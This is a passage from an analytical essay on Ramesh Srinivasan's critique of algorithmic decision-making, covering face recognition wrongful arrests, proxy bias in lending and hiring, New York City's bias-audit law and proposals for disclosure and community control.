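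Srinivasan and Bermudez cite a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which they say found Amazon's Rekognition software racially discriminatory. The ACLU compared photos of members of Congress with a gallery of mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people of color. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence cutoff of 80%, though the company recommended 99% for police work, and that the mix of faces in the gallery might have skewed the result. The ACLU answered that a default that produces such errors is itself dangerous. Amazon's objections make the test a poor measure of how biased Rekognition was when used carefully, but they are a weaker defense when the software is used carelessly, and most of the known harm has involved careless use.

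As of March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests had been documented in the United States after a false face recognition match, and most of the victims were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face and police arrested him without other evidence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers detained her over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited before her arrest.

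The nine known cases are a minimum, though that is a small number for a technology that about a tenth of US police departments use. Defendants can't blame a face recognition search if they never learn that it produced the first lead, so the secrecy that Srinivasan criticizes also makes the damage hard to count.

### The police case, and the reply

Police value face recognition software because it gives them a name when they have only a picture. In the first five years of its use, New York's police made 2,878 arrests that began with face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police credit it with 100 arrests using mounted cameras, including the arrest of a suspected kidnapper. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

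The arrest figures don't show how many of the suspects were guilty, or how many of them detectives would have found anyway. The cases of missing children are a better argument, since relatives can confirm who a child is and a mistake is less likely to put anyone in jail.

A common compromise is to let the software suggest a name and have an officer check it. The Federation of American Scientists considers this insufficient, because the software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to fail on the pictures that people also find hard. Also, a search of millions of faces is designed to find people who look like the suspect, so an officer or witness shown an innocent lookalike may well accept the match. A stricter rule would require evidence unrelated to the face, such as phone records or proof that the person was in the state where the crime happened. That rule might have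 spared Gatlin and the grandmother, whatever the software's error rate.

### Would accurate face recognition be acceptable?

Critics object that face recognition makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Improving the software weakens this objection but strengthens another, that a system which makes no mistakes would let a government follow anyone anywhere.

Better accuracy weakens the objection about mistakes, though more slowly than vendors suggest. If police searches wrongly matched 1 person in 1,000 from one group and 23 in 1,000 from another, a new version with a tenth as many errors for both would narrow the gap from 22 people per 1,000 to about 2. Members of the second group would still be 23 times as likely to be wrongly matched. If police responded by running ten times as many searches, they would wrongly match as many people as before.

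The objection about tracking gets stronger as face recognition becomes more accurate. Buolamwini argues that even flawless face recognition would be dangerous, because it could single people out for their religion or for going near an abortion clinic. She describes a tenant with vision loss, in housing with federally funded cameras, who nearly faced eviction after the system indicated that she had lent her entry fob to someone else, a friend bringing groceries. As far as the account shows, the software was correct, and the harm came from using it to enforce a trivial rule. On a far larger scale, the Chinese government has used face recognition to watch the Uyghur population.

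Srinivasan objects to face recognition mostly because it makes mistakes. In the CNN piece, he and Bermudez say that it has tended to "reinforce and normalize racial and gendered biases", a charge a vendor could answer with a better product. In the Big Think talk, he objects to tracking itself, saying that phones track their owners around the clock in ways they know nothing about. If he applied that objection to face recognition, it would hold even if the software became more accurate.

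Srinivasan and Bermudez want companies and agencies to notify people whenever they encounter a system such as face recognition. This remedy is limited against mass tracking. A sign telling marchers that cameras are identifying them might frighten some of them into going home, and it would not settle the useful question of whether the police may track them at all.

### Credit, hiring and proxies

Srinivasan has published little on credit and even less on hiring. He and Bermudez list bank loans, insurance and housing among the decisions that algorithms drive, and he adds work in his Five Books interview. But he does not examine a particular lender or hiring program there, so the argument has to depend on other people's cases.

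Both fields share the problem of the *proxy*, a piece of information that stands in for another. WIRED's *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* warns that mortgage algorithms can readily pick up the link between certain ZIP codes and race or poverty. Suppose a lender never asks about race, but approves 80% of applicants from one ZIP code and 50% from another:

| | Applicants | Black applicants | Approval rate |
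|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code A | 1,000 | 100 | 80% |
| ZIP code B | 1,000 | 800 | 50% |

Within each area, the lender treats Black and other applicants identically, but it approves 480 of the 900 Black applicants (53%) and 820 of the 1,100 others (75%) because most Black applicants live in B. Deleting the ZIP code may not help much if the program can get nearly the same information from an applicant's school or employer. The lender may reply that people in B do default more often, which again raises the question of what counts as a good reason.

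In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that one of its models scored applicants partly on the average default rate of the college they had attended, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Under such a model, a careful borrower could lose points because former classmates had defaulted. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the practice was illegal.

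The leading case in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Neither ruling found that the software was biased, and Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

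The case supports Srinivasan's argument about opacity more than his argument about bias. Mobley had to guess from the time an email was sent that a machine had rejected him, and he had to sue for any chance of finding out how.

### When the law already requires reasons

Federal law in the United States gives rejected borrowers a right to an explanation that it doesn't generally give rejected job applicants like Mobley. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, added in guidance that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain.

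Srinivasan's argument is therefore weaker for credit than for hiring. An applicant who learns that the lender refused her over an unpaid debt can show that she paid it, even if she never sees the formula. The duty also gives lenders a reason to avoid models they can't explain.

It does much less about proxies. Suppose the letter correctly cites a short credit history. The applicant still can't tell whether the lender approved white applicants with equally short histories, or whether a different measure of reliability would have served the lender just as well. Each letter concerns one person, but this kind of discrimination shows up only when somebody compares thousands of decisions.

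## Disclosure, public audits and community control: his remedies

Srinivasan's main remedy for hidden and biased systems is a *digital bill of rights*, a set of legal rights over data and algorithms that he and Bermudez proposed in their June 2020 CNN piece. They want disclosure of "what data is being collected about us, by whom, and for what purposes", as quoted by UCLA. They also ask for public governance and auditing of algorithms and face recognition, payment for people whose data companies profit from, and antitrust investigations of the big technology companies. *Beyond the Valley* had already called for affected communities to take part in design.

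### Disclosure to whom?

The bill's wording covers data about people, but not the rules used to turn that data into a decision. In his Quartz essay, Srinivasan goes further and urges users to press Google and Facebook to reveal how their algorithms work. He doesn't say who should receive which information. A rejected tenant needs her own file and the reason for the refusal so she can correct mistakes. A regulator needs thousands of files to compare groups, and a city council considering buying a program needs its error rates.

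Collins, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects in *The Privacy Debate Reveals How Big Tech's "Transparency and User Control" Arguments* that openness toward users has already failed in privacy. American privacy rules have long relied on "notice and choice", under which a company explains its data practices and anyone who keeps using the site counts as having agreed. This protects people only if they read the policies, understand them and can realistically go elsewhere. An algorithm is harder to explain than a privacy policy, and tenant-screening and hiring programs usually leave the person no choice. Collins would treat a harmful algorithm like a defective product, which the manufacturer must fix.

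Her objection rules out disclosure as a complete remedy, but it mostly concerns disclosure to consumers. ProPublica's reporters could find a pattern in the COMPAS scores because they had thousands of them. If the county had mailed each defendant only their own score, no one would have seen the pattern. Disclosure is most useful to people who already have some power, such as a judge, a reporter or a regulator, so a good disclosure law would specify who gets the information and what they can do with it.

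The same essay defends the secrecy of the Zuni, a Native American people in New Mexico, who told Srinivasan that their sacred knowledge could bring curses on the world if it fell into the wrong hands. Jim Enote, the director of the Zuni museum, told ICT, a Native American news outlet, that its staff share ceremonial knowledge only with people initiated by a Zuni religious society.

These positions are compatible if the duty to be open falls on people who hold power over others. Srinivasan doesn't state that rule in the essay, but it fits his examples, since keeping a Zuni ceremony private doesn't involve judging other people, as setting bail does. Size is a poor guide to who holds such power, because Northpointe was tiny next to Google, yet its scores could affect a prison sentence, and a tribal council has real power over its own members. A more exact test is whether somebody is using the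 secret to judge a person who can't see it. The Zuni could then keep their ceremonies private, but a tribal housing office that ranked applicants with a hidden formula would owe them an explanation.

### Who does the audit?

An *algorithm audit* is a structured test of how a system behaves. The bill of rights calls for public auditing but doesn't specify who would do it, which affects what an audit can find. A firm hired by the company gets real data, but it also wants to be hired again, and the client often decides what to test. A regulator can demand records that the company would rather withhold, but it needs staff who can interpret them. Outsiders such as ProPublica and The Markup are independent of the company, but they had to work from public records and a link on a police website.

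New York City has tried audits that companies pay for. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must pay an independent auditor to test it every year, and must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

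The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. The test covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so it would not help assess the age claim in the Workday case. It also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers, since a program that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

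Few employers have published anything. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. By early November 2024, 116 audits were known to be public.

These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the law leaves employers wide discretion to decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that gives equal weight to the software's score and the interview is exempt. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, which is the "null compliance" of the title. Nearly all the audits the students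 found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had an incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

In the latest official review of the law, in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department in charge. The city had received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. With so few notices posted, the low number of complaints does not show that employers were obeying the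 law.

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, had made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. More inspectors can catch defective audits, but they can't change the definition that lets employers exempt themselves.

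Some critics call bias audits a ritual in which a company pays a firm, posts a table and carries on as before. That fairly describes the New York law as written, because no audit result obliges an employer to change anything. A bad ratio could still help a rejected applicant sue for *disparate impact*, meaning a practice that disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it. But according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, a federal memo argued in June 2026 that enforcing the disparate impact rule contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination.

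The city could strengthen the audits by requiring employers to register any scoring software they use, and by banning tools with low ratios unless the employer shows that the scores predict good work. Legislators would then have to choose a measure of fairness, and they would face the same conflicts that arise over COMPAS.

### Advice, joint design and refusal

*Participatory design* means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Srinivasan's proposal would give the people whom courts and police most often criminalize more or less power depending on the form their participation takes. In a consultation, they give their opinions and the system's owner decides. In joint design, they share in decisions about what the system does. If they have the power to refuse the system, they can stop it.

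Srinivasan, Boast and colleagues (2009) noted in *Digital Museums and Diverse Cultural Knowledges* that museums were inviting indigenous communities to advise on exhibitions, while staff experts kept control of the permanent catalog. A community member could download a podcast of a curator describing an object, but couldn't directly change the description.

The Zuni museum gained more control than that. ICT reports that the museum built a system combining records of more than 10,000 Zuni items from other museums. Zuni staff could add comments, recordings and videos, and decide whether to share them with the museums that held the objects. *Designing Technology to Support Non-Western Community Knowledge* describes a similar aim for Srinivasan's own Zuni project, which is to treat each side's account as sovereign instead of filtering it through a museum's existing categories. Zuni staff have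 a real power to refuse, but only over their own knowledge, not over the objects.

### The village with cameras

Srinivasan's most systematic evidence on community control comes from a study in Andhra Pradesh, India, between 2006 and 2008. Srinivasan (2012), in *Rethinking Digital Cultures and Divides*, compared two farming villages 15 kilometers apart, Ardhavaram and Kesavaram, where about half the people could read. After several months of fieldwork, his team formed a discussion group of 12 to 15 residents in each village. The team gave the Ardhavaram group two video cameras and almost no instruction beyond how to work them. Over the next 16 months, both groups met regularly to discuss their village's development, but only the Ardhavaram group used videos in its discussions.

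At first, both groups expected the government or charities to solve their problems. From the third meeting, members in Ardhavaram began discussing what they could do themselves, and they rated their own influence higher in surveys. People outside the group also began using the cameras and showed their videos in homes around the village. The videos' subjects changed from complaints to local achievements, such as a family's new farming method, and some villagers wanted to put videos about broken government promises on YouTube. In Kesavaram, a landowner kept saying that solutions depended "on hope and time".

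Srinivasan sensibly had the same fieldworker ask the same questions in both villages, alternate which he visited first, and interview people individually in case louder members dominated the meetings. But the study compared only one village with cameras to one without. If one of them was going to become more active anyway, because of a good harvest or an energetic teacher, there was an even chance that it would be the one with the cameras. Surveying the same dozen people repeatedly does not solve this problem. If there were ten pairs of villages and a coin toss assigned the cameras in each pair, the camera village would come out ahead in all ten by luck alone only once in 1,024 times.

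The groups also differed from the start, because the team chose members in Kesavaram to span generations, castes and levels of education, and members in Ardhavaram to span incomes, generations and genders. Kesavaram received no other new equipment or activity in place of the cameras, so the effect of video is hard to separate from the excitement of getting something new, although interest lasted all 16 months. The results mostly cover what people said and felt, not whether the village got cleaner water or better schools.

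The study shows that people with little schooling can put an unfamiliar technology to uses its suppliers didn't plan, which is useful evidence against designers who assume they know what a community needs. It is weaker evidence about joint design, because the villagers had no part in making the cameras they used. The team also left out community leaders and people who had clashed with one another. A panel on police software could hardly exclude people in conflict, since it would need both burglary victims and people whom officers had repeatedly stopped for no reason.

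### Token participation, and the case for abolition

Srinivasan recognizes that a company can hold a few workshops, ignore what it hears and then advertise the product as community-designed. He told the media theorist Lovink (2017), in *Tech Anthropology Today*, that "participation" on corporate platforms often does little for any grassroots cause, and that he works only where a community has invited him and on projects it owns. Lovink made a related complaint that *Whose Global Village?* contains no interview excerpts and rarely quotes local leaders directly. The complaint applies less to the Andhra Pradesh article, which quotes several villagers by name.

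Participation is more than a token if participants can change the system's goal or reject the system. Suppose a police department invites residents to a design workshop to improve a program that forecasts burglaries. They might persuade the department to drop drug arrests from the data and shrink the patrol zones. But if they conclude that the money should go to street lighting instead, the workshop gives them no way to redirect it.

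Groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigned against PredPol in Los Angeles, want to abolish some police technologies instead of redesigning them. They fear that residents who help improve a surveillance program will make it look legitimate and help it survive. In the excerpt from *Beyond the Valley*, Srinivasan instead hopes to design tools in the spirit of compassion and restorative justice.

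Redesign makes sense when an institution has to make the decision anyway, as when a court decides whom to release before trial. The case for abolition is better when the software gives the state a new power, such as following every face in a crowd, because rejecting the software only means the state doesn't gain that power. Some governments have chosen abolition. Santa Cruz, California, an early customer of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025, the European Union has forbidden systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Srinivasan could include both approaches by giving communities the right to refuse a tool before they start to design it.

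### Do audits need new owners?

Srinivasan's wider program would also change who owns and profits from technology. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Ghosh and Srinivasan (2021) responded to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal that platforms hand content moderation to outside providers, known as middleware. They argued that this would not be enough, because the platforms' power comes from collecting data, building detailed profiles and using them to control what each person sees. Their remedy combines privacy, algorithmic transparency and competition. In *A new social contract for technology*, Srinivasan and Ghosh (2022) called for principles that would bind both technology companies and states.

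Antitrust action could weaken a company that ignores its users, but it would do little for people judged by software. Companies that sell hiring software compete for employers, not applicants. And three small companies that train on the same skewed records may all produce biased programs.

Paying people for their data has a similar limit. If a company made $60 billion a year from three billion users and divided it all equally among them, each would receive $20, which is poor compensation for a lost job. Payment is also hard to reconcile with Srinivasan's view, in the CNN piece, that data are traces of people's creativity and relationships and belong to them alone, and people who need the $20 may be the first to sell their data.

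His best example of different ownership is Telecomunicaciones Indígenas Comunitarias (TIC), a cooperative, community-run phone network in Oaxaca. Commercial companies had mostly passed over the region's mountain villages as too small and poor. Srinivasan's *In Oaxaca, an Unlikely Union Between Hackers and Indigenous Peoples* reports that users pay 42 pesos a month, about $2, and that most of the money stays in the community to cover electricity, labor and internet access. He counts at least 63 communities and more than 3,500 users. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, 14 operating communities cover the 63 localities.

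The cooperative shows that poor and remote communities can run complex technology, but not that ownership frees them from big companies. TIC had to fight legal battles for the right to use radio frequencies, and it often routes long-distance calls through servers in the United States. After the network succeeded in the town of Talea, the multinational Movistar built a tower there and took some of the network's customers, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015).

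Community ownership is also hard to apply to courts and hiring. The people who use a phone network can own it because they want the same thing from it, but defendants can't own the court that judges them, and job applicants don't own the employer.

Audits of hiring, lending and sentencing can therefore work without the ownership reforms. The law already forbids discrimination in those fields, and New York's law is weak in its scope and enforcement, which the city can change without altering who owns the companies. Public ownership wouldn't remove the need for audits either. City & State New York (2026) reports that a state review of New York City's own AI use found that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. Ownership matters more for social media and search, where no law defines a fair ranking. An audit might establish that a feed promotes anger because anger sells advertising,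 but the owner could accept the finding and leave the feed unchanged.

### Boards chosen by lot

Another way to bring in the public is to choose a board at random, as courts choose juries, and give its members time to question experts and reach a decision. Ireland did this on a much harder subject, its constitutional ban on abortion. From 2016 its Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen to match the population, considered the ban and recommended changing it, and voters repealed it in 2018.

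Choosing board members at random partly answers the question of who speaks for a community, because neither the company nor the loudest campaigners can pick them. But it may leave out the people who matter most to Srinivasan. If 2% of a city's adults have been through its criminal courts recently, a random board of 50 will have one such member on average, and a 36% chance of having none. A city could reserve some seats for them, or let the random board decide whether to buy a system and ask the people most affected to help design it. Either board would be another form of consultation if the city could ignore its decision.

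### What had become law by late 2026

Disclosure has made the most progress. California's privacy law, which took effect in January 2020, before the digital bill of rights appeared, lets residents ask businesses what data they collect about them and why. Rules the state adopted in 2025 will require businesses, from January 2027, to notify people before using automated systems for major decisions such as hiring. According to Mills, Connecticut has required employers since October 2026 to state in writing whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use.

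Compulsory audits are less common. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law without requiring an audit, though employers can use evidence of testing in their defense. In July, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described growing pressure on employers there. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year, which creates the same conflict of interest as in New York. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) concluded in September that American AI laws were still limited in number and reach.

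Payment for personal data remains a proposal in the United States. Federal antitrust investigators were examining Google when Srinivasan and Bermudez wrote, and in August 2024 a judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

Community control has advanced mainly in cities. In Oakland, California, the police need the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. A commission of residents reviews each request first, but it can only advise the council.
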